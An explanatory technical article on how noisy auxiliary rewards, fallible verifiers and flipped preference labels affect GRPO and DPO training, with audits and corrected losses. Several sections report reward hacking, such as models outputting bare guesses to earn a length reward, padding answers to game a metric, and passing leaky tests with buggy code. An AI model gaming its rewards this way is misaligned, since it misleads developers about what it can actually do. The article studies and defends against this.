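# Handling noisy auxiliary reward and preference signals during model training

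## Auxiliary training signals and how they mislead

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its responses and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers combine several scores. One score measures progress on the main objective, such as increasing the share of mathematics problems the model solves. The others are auxiliary signals, which are rewards, preference labels or losses that help training along or encourage a desired property, such as brevity or readable prose. Some auxiliary signals are wrong much of the time, some are wrong in a consistent direction, and either fault can damage performance on the main objective. Methods for limiting this damage draw on older statistical work on mislabelled data and on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward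 for each and shifts towards those that earned more. In reinforcement learning, the score for the main objective is called the primary reward.

### Three rewards on one problem

For example, a model learning mathematics by reinforcement learning might be given the problem of finding the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. The answer is 4. Each response receives three rewards. A verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects answers, gives 1 for a final answer of 4 and 0 otherwise. A length reward gives 1 for any response shorter than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). A reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to score responses, adds between 0 and 1 for general quality.

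Correctness is the primary reward here, and the other two are auxiliary. The developers' true objective is presumably a model that reasons soundly on problems it has never seen and explains its reasoning clearly. No training signal measures this exactly, so even the primary reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. Training on a proxy can raise the measured reward while the true objective gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small controlled experiment in which training against a fallible verifier raised the share of test responses the verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

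Auxiliary rewards can cause a similar failure even when the verifier works. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with the first two of the three rewards, and they give this problem as an example. When trained on correctness alone, the model worked through the problem in 205 tokens and answered 4. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, it answered 1 in eight tokens, with no working.

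Why would the model stop solving problems when the sum still pays for solving them? The reason lies in how a reward becomes a change in the model. Li and colleagues studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model samples a group of responses, every response receives a reward r, and GRPO computes an advantage for response i:

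A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage measures how much better a response scored than its comparison group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger update. An earlier method, PPO, trains another network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

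Suppose the model samples four responses to the remainder problem, with the invented scores below.

| Response | Correctness | Length | Reward model | Total | Advantage from correctness alone | Advantage from total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working, answer 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| Bare answer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Bare answer 16 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
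| Fluent working, answer 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.58 | −1.71 |

The correctness reward alone would make all three wrong responses less likely. The total reward instead makes the two bare guesses more likely, and together they are reinforced as much as the one correct solution. Guessing is also easier than solving the problem. If the next group contains three guesses and no solution, nothing in that group will move the model back toward solving.

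*RePO* (2025) points out that the advantage is zero when every response in a group earns the same reward. If no response in the group solves the problem, correctness therefore contributes nothing, and the whole update comes from the auxiliary signals, length and the reward model.

The sizes developers choose for auxiliary rewards can make the problem worse. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists the components of its coding reward: 1.0 for passing all tests, 1.0 for avoiding trivial programs, 0.5 for the right tags, 0.5 for code that parses and 0.1 for a non-empty reasoning block. A program that fails its tests can still earn 2.1 of the 3.1 points. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any points that every response in the group earns. The auxiliary rewards do harm when responses in a group differ in format or length and those differences affect the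 reward much more than the difference in correctness.

Some real training runs combine all three kinds of reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to write long factual answers, and adds a reward-model score, a format reward and a length penalty to its factuality objective. The length penalty is zero up to a chosen length, then falls linearly to −1 at the maximum length. If the maximum is 1,000 tokens and the penalty starts at 800, a 900-token answer loses 0.5 points.

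The length reward in the remainder problem counts tokens correctly but still does damage because it competes with the main objective. In a milder case, *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that a penalty on reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens cut accuracy on its benchmark, CL-bench, from 24.6 to 20.91, possibly because some tasks need many steps. In *CLARity* (2025), a reward for consistent reasoning that relied on matching fixed text patterns lowered accuracy on validation questions by 11.4%, as the model learned to write short responses that fit the patterns. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered coding results, but defends the reward because people find the output more readable. Whether such a loss counts as damage depends on the true objective.

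### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

The reward-model score has a further weakness, which it inherits from the labels behind it. Annotators seldom give responses absolute marks. They compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one, which yields a preference pair: two responses and a label marking the better. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that an annotator chooses response a over response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

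P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A reward model learns its scores by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs, where σ converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that the first response is preferred. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2.20 gives 90%. Reinforcement learning then raises the average score of the model being trained, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

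Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their argument takes three steps. For any reward r, the best policy under the drift penalty (a policy is simply the model viewed as a distribution over responses) has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r expresses the reward through the policy itself, as β times the logarithm of the policy's probability over the reference's, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so the common term cancels. What remains is an implicit reward,

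s(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where π(y) is the probability of response y under the model in training and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, both given the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implicit reward where the reward model's score stood:

DPO loss = −log σ( s(chosen) − s(rejected) )

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training on a pair widens the margin in favour of the chosen response, with a weight equal to σ(s(rejected) − s(chosen)), apart from a constant factor. The weight is small when the model already ranks the pair as the label does and large when it ranks the pair the other way. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important for stability. With clean labels, it usefully concentrates training on the model's mistakes, but it also gives a wrong label a large weight when the model ranks the pair correctly. For example,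 if the model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 2.20, a correct label gets a weight of 0.10 and a wrong one gets 0.90.

### Kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is the random flip, where an annotator slips or misreads the screen and records the wrong preference. Every label has the same probability of being flipped, called the flip rate. Most experiments in this field flip a chosen share of labels at random, since the experimenters then know which labels are wrong.

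Real errors more often depend on the example. Annotators are likely to make more mistakes on long technical answers than on short jokes, and on close calls than on obvious ones. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compared random and example-dependent errors in simulations where the true preference is a direction in a feature space. They flipped labels either at random or depending on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Over the same range of flip rates, the direction that DPO learned was off by an average angle of 0.383 with random flips and 0.591 with feature-dependent flips, compared with about 0.15 for a fit to the correct labels.

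When two responses are tied in quality and the annotator has to choose one, the annotator in effect picks at random. Neither label is correct, so reversing it doesn't help. The DPO loss on a single labelled pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so training treats the random choice as a real preference and keeps strengthening it for as long as the rest of the data allows.

Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction. The best-known example is length bias, where annotators, or a reward model that has learned from them, favour the longer response whether or not it is better. Automatic metrics can have the same fault. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions in a clip and is rewarded according to a metric that ignores synonyms. Extra words carried no penalty and might match the reference answer, so the model learned to list emotions at length. Such bias is a special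 case of error that depends on the example, and the most dangerous one for training, because a model can easily make its answers longer. A reward model that scores jokes erratically gives the policy much less to exploit than one that overrates long answers.

### How flips move the optimum of DPO

The effect of flips on DPO has an exact form, at least in an idealized case. Take one pair, a and b, and let η be the true preference rate, the share of careful annotators who would choose a. Suppose η = 0.9. The remaining tenth are not mistaken, they simply disagree. Now flip each label with probability ε. The observed rate q at which labels favour a becomes

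q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η)

With ε = 0.2 this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Write u for the margin in favour of a. Labels favour a with probability q and b with probability 1 − q, so the average DPO loss on the pair is

L(u) = −q log σ(u) − (1 − q) log σ(−u)

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, differentiate this and obtain σ(u) − q. The second derivative, σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), is always positive, so the loss has a single minimum, where σ(u) = q. Solving for u gives

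u* = log( q / (1 − q) )

Clean labels give preference log-odds of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, while labels with 20% flips give log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, less than half. With β = 1, a model trained on clean labels would multiply the reference model's odds of a over b by 9, and one trained on flipped labels would multiply them by about 2.8.

The same formula gives the learned margin for other cases:

| True preference rate | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
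|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Label flips shrink the margin most for clear-cut pairs. With 20% flips, no margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however obvious the better response, and the gap between a strong preference and an overwhelming one shrinks from 2.40 to 0.30. The better response still ranks higher as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Rearranging the formula for q gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½), so q stays on the same side of one half as η.

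Annotation errors that favour one kind of response can reverse the learned preference. Suppose response a is both better and shorter, and 90% of annotators should choose it. If half of that 90% choose the longer response instead, and nobody errs in the other direction, then q = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The learned margin is −0.20, and DPO teaches the model to favour the worse response.

The derivation assumes unlimited labels and a model that can set the margin of each pair independently. Neither assumption holds in practice, and flipped labels hurt real training runs even when the preference order should survive. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped at random. They then used a reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means parity.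 The win rate was 45.9% at 10% flips, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. Part of the loss probably comes from smaller margins, which leave the model closer to where it started, and some of the rest from chance variation in a finite dataset. The reward model may be biased, but the decline is steady and much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

### Why more data helps with some errors only

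Collecting more labels reduces the scatter in the estimated preference. If n annotators label the same pair independently, the share choosing a varies around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). For q = 0.74, that is 0.044 with 100 labels and 0.004 with 10,000. But the estimate converges to 0.74 rather than the true preference of 0.9, because even random flips bias the size of the preference. More data can't remove this bias, but a known flip rate, here 0.2, can be used to correct it: (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.9.

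The two kinds of error differ more sharply in how they affect the order of the two responses. With random flips at 20%, a single label favors the better response 74% of the time, and a majority of five does so 89% of the time. With the length bias from the earlier example, adding labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A single label is right 45% of the time, a majority of five 41%, and a majority of 101 only about 16%.

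Averaging reward scores reduces random error but not systematic error. If a reward model overrates long answers by 0.3 points and also errs at random with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over 10,000 long answers shrinks the random part to 0.01 but leaves the 0.3 unchanged. Averaging over several reward models doesn't remove errors they share, and Li and colleagues note that such ensembles do share systematic errors. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards whatever scores well, so a consistent error of 0.3 in favour of length can push the policy towards longer answers.

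### Four responses

Developers can correct the loss by rewriting its formula so that the expected effect of the flips cancels out. They can filter the data, dropping examples or scores that look unreliable, such as those on which several reward models disagree. They can reweight the data, multiplying each example's loss by an estimate of its reliability. Some learn these weights by meta-learning, adjusting them according to how well the trained model performs on an outer objective. This objective is often the model's loss on a trusted set, a small held-out set of examples whose labels the developers take as correct. Developers can also gate an auxiliary reward, giving it only when a response has received the primary one. *GDPO* (2026) does this with a length reward that only correct answers receive.

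## Measuring how reliable a signal is

Before training on a signal, developers can estimate how often it is wrong and which way its errors lean. They take a sample of its labels or scores and compare them with more careful judgements. A sensible audit runs as follows:

1. Decide what counts as an error, and let the checkers record ties and prompts too vague to judge.
2. Draw a random sample from the data that training will use. For a verifier or reward model, this means responses from the model the developers are about to train.
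3. Ask careful checkers to label the sample again, without showing them the original labels and with the responses in random order.
4. Calculate the error rate and its margin of uncertainty.
5. Compare error rates across features that training could exploit, such as length or a confident tone, and across annotators and dates.
6. Repeat the check during training, because the model's responses change.

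Checkers need to be able to mark a prompt as vague, because a label that looks wrong often hasn't been flipped. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared the labels in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, with the preferences of six reward models, and read 50 pairs where most of the six contradicted the label. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that supplied no product data. Some of the labels were correct. If checkers could choose only "right" or "wrong", the poor prompts would be recorded as flipped labels. Yeh and Li also note that preference datasets have no ground truth, so they could not measure how many bad labels each cleaning method caught or how many good ones it flagged. Developers can estimate both on their own data by relabelling a sample.

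The date of each label matters because annotators' standards can drift over a project. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers shorter-term changes, where annotation conditions affect how one person judges. For example, if tired annotators skim and pick the longer answer, labels from late in a shift would have a length bias that the overall error rate doesn't show.

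Relabelling reveals little about a length reward, because the reward can count tokens perfectly and still harm the model. A short training run on that reward alone (covered later, with the methods for combining rewards) is more informative.

### Disagreement between annotators

Disagreement is easier to measure than error, because some datasets contain several judgements of each pair of responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two such datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference.

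By that count, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so measuring agreement on that version would give too high a figure.

These percentages are not flip rates. When Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs, they found that most disagreements came from differences in taste or from ambiguous prompts. One pair might have several causes:

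| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes or garbled text in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row comes closest to annotation error, since one annotator may have missed a mistake that another caught. In the other rows, both annotators may have reported their preferences accurately. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

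Treating all disagreement as error loses information. Developers usually reduce several judgements to a majority label, which discards the size of the minority. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores and found that it predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses where annotators agreed on a preference and 1.22 where they diverged. The model therefore still predicted a fairly large gap on pairs that had divided people.

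A single annotator can give inconsistent answers, which differences in taste between people cannot explain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that each annotator gave to pairs of similar prompts, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as a conflict. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs in PRISM, a dataset of human preference scores, and on about a third in a second dataset, PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified because the prompts were not identical, but the result makes it hard to treat every label as a stable opinion.

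### Estimating a flip rate

Suppose checkers relabel 400 randomly chosen pairs and find 60 wrong labels. The estimated flip rate is 60/400, or 15%. Its standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 15% plus or minus 3.5 points. A sample of 100 pairs would give plus or minus 7 points, and halving the original interval would take 1,600 pairs.

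An interval of plus or minus 3.5 points is narrow enough for many purposes. If labels favour one response 74% of the time, a 15% flip rate implies a true preference rate of 84%, by the correction given earlier. Flip rates from 11.5% to 18.5% imply true preference rates from 81% to 88%.

The calculation assumes that the checkers are always right. If they err independently with probability e, the two sets of labels will differ at a rate

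D = ε(1 − e) + (1 − ε)e

where ε is the true flip rate. Solving for the flip rate gives ε = (D − e) / (1 − 2e). With D = 0.15 and checkers who err 5% of the time, the flip rate is about 11%. If the checkers are no better than the original annotators, so that e = ε, it is only about 8%. The correction fails when both groups make the same mistakes. Two groups that both favour long answers will agree on many wrong labels, and the audit will report a flip rate that is too low.

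The same 400 pairs can also reveal a bias in the original labels, provided the checkers don't share it. Suppose the label favours the longer response in 250 pairs and is wrong in 52 of them (21%), and favours the shorter response in 150 pairs and is wrong in 8 (5%). The gap of about 15 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who looked only at the overall error rate of 15% would miss the length bias, and might choose a correction designed for random flips.

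### What one label can reveal

A flip rate is the share of labels that are wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. Luo and colleagues worked out how well anyone could identify a flip from a single label. For a pair with true margin d, the recorded label either matches a careful annotator's choice or reverses it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a matching label favours the better response with probability σ(|d|), and a reversed label does so with probability 1 − σ(|d|).

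If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it favours the worse response. This rule is wrong with probability

1 − σ(|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The error is about 27% at d = 1, 12% at d = 2 and 4.7% at d = 3. No method can do better from one label, and this rule already uses the true margin, which developers don't have. Errors remain because careful annotators sometimes prefer the less popular response, and their labels can't be told apart from flipped ones.

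Flips are usually rarer than the even odds assumed in this calculation, so a suspicious label is weaker evidence of a flip. With a 15% flip rate and d = 2, about 23% of labels favour the worse response. Flips account for 13 of those 23 percentage points and faithful reports of a minority preference for the other 10, so only 57% of the suspicious labels are flips. At d = 1 the share drops to 32%, so reversing every suspicious label would introduce more errors than it removed.

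Finding every flip in a dataset is even harder. Luo and colleagues prove that it is possible when every margin exceeds log n by a fixed proportion, where n is the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, log n is 9.9, and at that margin a careful annotator would choose the worse response about once in 20,000 judgements. They also show that, when flipped and faithful labels are equally likely, the chance of finding every flip falls to zero as the dataset grows if a fixed share of pairs has margins below some constant. Few real preferences have margins as large as the first result requires. In language-model training, their algorithm, RW-DPO, lowers the weight of suspicious labels instead of reversing them.

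### What repeated labels add

More labels per pair make such judgements much more reliable, provided that annotators choose independently. Suppose a software fault may have swapped the two responses in a pair, which would reverse every label on it. With d = 2, the best guess about whether they were swapped is wrong 12% of the time with one label and 1.4% of the time with a majority vote of five labels.

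Repeated labels also help to measure partial reliability. A single choice on one pair can't distinguish an annotator who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. Luo and colleagues note that estimating such intermediate reliabilities requires either repeated annotations or further assumptions about the structure of the errors. One common assumption is that each annotator has a fixed error rate, which developers can estimate from many pairs that several people have labelled.

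Even a perfectly measured split can have several explanations. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which annotators are noisier on some prompts than others:

P(a over b) = σ( (r(a) − r(b)) / k )

Here k is the noise level for the prompt. Doubling both the reward difference and k leaves the probability unchanged. A 60–40 split might therefore come from two responses of nearly equal quality, or from a clear difference in quality on a prompt that confuses annotators. Collecting more choices between the same two responses will not distinguish these cases.

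Asking annotators to judge the same pair again after a delay can help distinguish differences in taste from guessing. If they split evenly the first time because their tastes differ, most will repeat their original choices, but if they were guessing, about half will change their answers.

If developers have 400 checks to use, they can estimate an overall flip rate better by checking 400 pairs once each than by checking 80 pairs five times each. A sample of 80 pairs would have a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points even if the five checkers always reached the right verdict. Five checks per pair make more sense when developers need to trust the individual labels, as they do in a trusted set.

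### Measuring a verifier

A verifier can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and the two mistakes have different effects on training. Developers therefore measure them separately. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference is known as Youden's index:

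J = TPR − FPR

For example, suppose checkers collect 200 correct and 200 wrong answers from the model, and the verifier accepts 180 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Then TPR is 0.90, FPR is 0.15 and J is 0.75, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. If accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0, J is also the average reward for a correct answer minus the average for a wrong one. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, the verifier's decisions carry no information about correctness, and in theory, training reinforces wrong answers when J is below 0. Preference labels with a random flip rate ε have J = 1 − 2ε, so a 15% flip rate gives J = 0.70.

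The share of rewards that go to wrong answers also depends on how often the model is right. If 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, the verifier in the example accepts 90 correct answers and 135 wrong ones, so 60% of the rewards go to wrong answers. If 800 are correct, it accepts 720 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so only 4% of the rewards go to wrong answers. An audit on easy problems can therefore make a verifier look much safer than it will be on hard ones.

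J is also an average over tasks. A verifier may work well on most of them and accept nearly any answer on a few.

### Training on a leaky test suite

Automated software tests often have this uneven pattern of errors. If a task's tests miss a certain bug, they accept a program with that bug every time the model writes it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment to measure how such errors affect training, fixing the main hypotheses and thresholds before the training data existed.

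The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extension with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, with GRPO on 250 tasks. Programs earned the reward by passing the original tests in the leaky arm and the extra tests in the hardened arm. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, and both arms used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of compute. Zhang then scored both arms with extra tests on 128 unseen MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from a second benchmark, HumanEval+, and repeated the experiment with two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

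Before training, a cheap audit estimated how leaky each task was. The untrained model wrote 16 programs per task, and the audit calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This leakiness score correlated at 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On tasks the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The pattern held in the other two models:

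| Model family | Correlation of audit with false positives in training | Extra share of false positives on leaky tasks | False positives with real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 48% |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45% |
| Llama | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 63% |

Programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 more tasks that the audit had marked as clean. The audit's samples for those tasks were too small, with a median of 14 accepted programs. Even if none of 14 programs fails, the true leakiness could be as high as 23%. Developers can improve the audit with little added work by running the extra tests on programs that training produces anyway.

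The last column of the table shows that the extra tests were unreliable too. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs, and 47.57% contained real bugs. That estimate started at 68.84% and fell as the checking rules improved. The remaining programs often failed because the extra tests were wrong. In one task, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters. A bug in the reference solution makes 0 the expected answer for "Aaa", when the correct answer is 1. Treating the extra tests as ground truth would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

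The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more training reward than the hardened arm, but on unseen tasks the hardened arm was ahead by only 0.20 points. The 90% interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5 points. So the leak substantially inflated the measured reward but had little detectable effect on what the model learned. But both arms improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen MBPP tasks and by less than 2 points on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.7 points, which the data can't rule out, would be a sizeable part of the improvement.

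In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so GRPO gave positive advantages only to wrong programs and could have taught the model to write them. Yet the false-positive share of rewarded programs rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. On 9 of the 11 most persistent leaks, those outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Zhang interprets this to mean that the leaky tests selected errors the models already made and did not cause new ones.

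A preregistered follow-up doubled the training to 800 steps for the DeepSeek and Llama models and again found no growth. This is fairly strong evidence for DeepSeek but weaker for Llama, because the Llama test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

The main result may also hide losses on particular tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the Qwen runs, the hardened arm was 1.60 points ahead on unseen tasks whose original tests were leaky. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and the DeepSeek runs showed a gap in the opposite direction. All this evidence comes from small models, short programs and brief training. In the controlled experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, training did teach a model to exploit its verifier. An audit like Zhang's can therefore show where false rewards will go, but it can't predict how much harm they will do.

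The audit also found that fixing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives. Stronger models might help to find the bad programs. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the small models' programs without running them, it ranked a correct program above a buggy one about 89% of the time, compared with 62% for programs it had written itself. The two sets of programs were different, and a second model did about as poorly when Zhang had it judge DeepSeek's programs. The drop is therefore more likely to come from a stronger model's mistakes being harder to spot than from DeepSeek judging its own work.

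## Correcting the preference loss for wrong labels

Once developers have estimated a flip rate, they can keep every preference pair and change the DPO loss so that wrong labels affect training less. The simplest corrections apply one flip rate to the whole dataset. Others estimate each label's reliability from the model's margin on that pair. These can target individual errors, but they depend on the model already ranking most pairs correctly.

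### One flip rate for every pair

Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss at margin m. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the margin to −m and the loss to L(−m). Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in a 2023 technical note, mixes the two losses according to the flip rate ε:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)

This is a form of label smoothing, because it treats each label as (1 − ε) certain. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead subtract the second term and rescale:

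debiased loss = ( (1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m) ) / (1 − 2ε)

At a margin of 1, L(1) is 0.313 and L(−1) is 1.313. With a flip rate of 0.2, the losses are:

- plain DPO: 0.313
- smoothed: 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513
- debiased: (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020

The negative value makes sense when averaged with the loss for a flipped label. If an error reverses the label on this pair, the margin becomes −1 and the debiased loss is 1.647. The average over both cases is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this equality holds at any margin if the flips are random and the flip rate is known and below one half.

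The two corrections lead to very different models. In the earlier example, where 90% of careful annotators prefer response a, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the learned margin from 2.20 to 1.05. The debiased loss restores the margin to 2.20, while the smoothed loss lowers it further, to 0.59, because it adds artificial flips to the real ones. Smoothing can stop a model from becoming overconfident in wrong labels, but it doesn't undo the bias they cause.

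In an early test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the debiased loss, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. The researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, so the data was easier to learn from than most preference data.

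Later evidence on smoothing is mixed. In the language-model experiment by Luo and colleagues, smoothing did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate. But Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *PORT* that with 30% of labels flipped, smoothing raised LLaMA2-7B's win rate under a GPT judge from 56.8% to 60.5%, while the debiased loss reached 62.1%. Smoothing may help when a model would otherwise memorize the flipped labels, and may hurt when the main problem is that margins are already too small.

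### Why the debiased loss can be unstable

The debiased loss is correct on average over random label flips, but each pair usually has only one label. On that label, the plain DPO gradient has weight σ(−m), which approaches zero as the margin m grows. The debiased loss adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to this weight. At a flip rate ε of 0.2, the constant is 0.33, so the weight never falls below 0.33 even when the model fits the label almost perfectly.

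This constant also increases the weight of wrong labels. At a margin of −1, a flipped label has a weight of 0.73 under plain DPO and 1.06 under the debiased loss. If the same pair had many labels, the correct ones would outweigh the flipped one. But when a pair has only one label, a large model can fit the error separately, and the debiased loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The loss is −3.33 at a margin of 10 and has no minimum.

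Higher flip rates make the loss noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for a simplified class of models, the debiased loss needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

Overestimating the flip rate causes a different failure. Suppose the true flip rate is 10% but the developers assume 20%. If 82% of the labels favour response a, the correction gives an estimated true preference rate of (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103%. No finite margin matches that rate, so training would keep increasing the margin even with unlimited data. Developers whose audit leaves the flip rate uncertain should therefore lean towards a low estimate.

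A more stable alternative puts the flips inside the probability of the label:

noise-aware loss = −log( (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m) )

With the correct flip rate, the average of this loss is also lowest at a margin of 2.20. At 20% flips, the loss stays between 0.22 and 1.61, and labels that the model strongly contradicts have little effect. At a margin of −4, the gradient weight is 0.05, compared with 0.98 under plain DPO. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, the average relative error in the learned preference was 0.385 with this loss, 0.406 with the debiased loss and 0.632 with plain DPO.

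### Preparing for the worst case

Developers who don't know the flip rate can train against a range of possible datasets. Distributionally robust optimization does this by minimizing the model's loss on the worst-case dataset within a set distance of the original. Applied literally to preference pairs, this would give more weight to pairs with a high loss, which include many flipped labels. The method would therefore amplify the errors it is meant to resist.

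Dr. DPO, the method in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), starts from the same framework but gives high-loss pairs less weight. Its loss is

−τ log( average of e^(−L/τ) )

where τ controls how strongly the weights vary. A very large τ gives the ordinary average. At τ = 1, each pair's weight is proportional to σ(m), the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. For labels with margins of 2 and −2, these weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Plain DPO multiplies their gradients by 0.12 and 0.88, so the two effects cancel and both labels pull equally hard. A wrong label no longer has a louder voice than a correct one, but all margins start at zero, so Dr. DPO offers no protection until the model has learned something.

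Many worst-case methods let the adversary alter prompts and responses as well as labels. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that this makes training too cautious, since it guards against text the model will rarely meet. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary change only the preference rate. If a share q of labels favours response a, the adversary can move that share by up to

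√( ρq(1 − q) )

where ρ sets the degree of caution. It always moves the rate against the response that the model ranks first.

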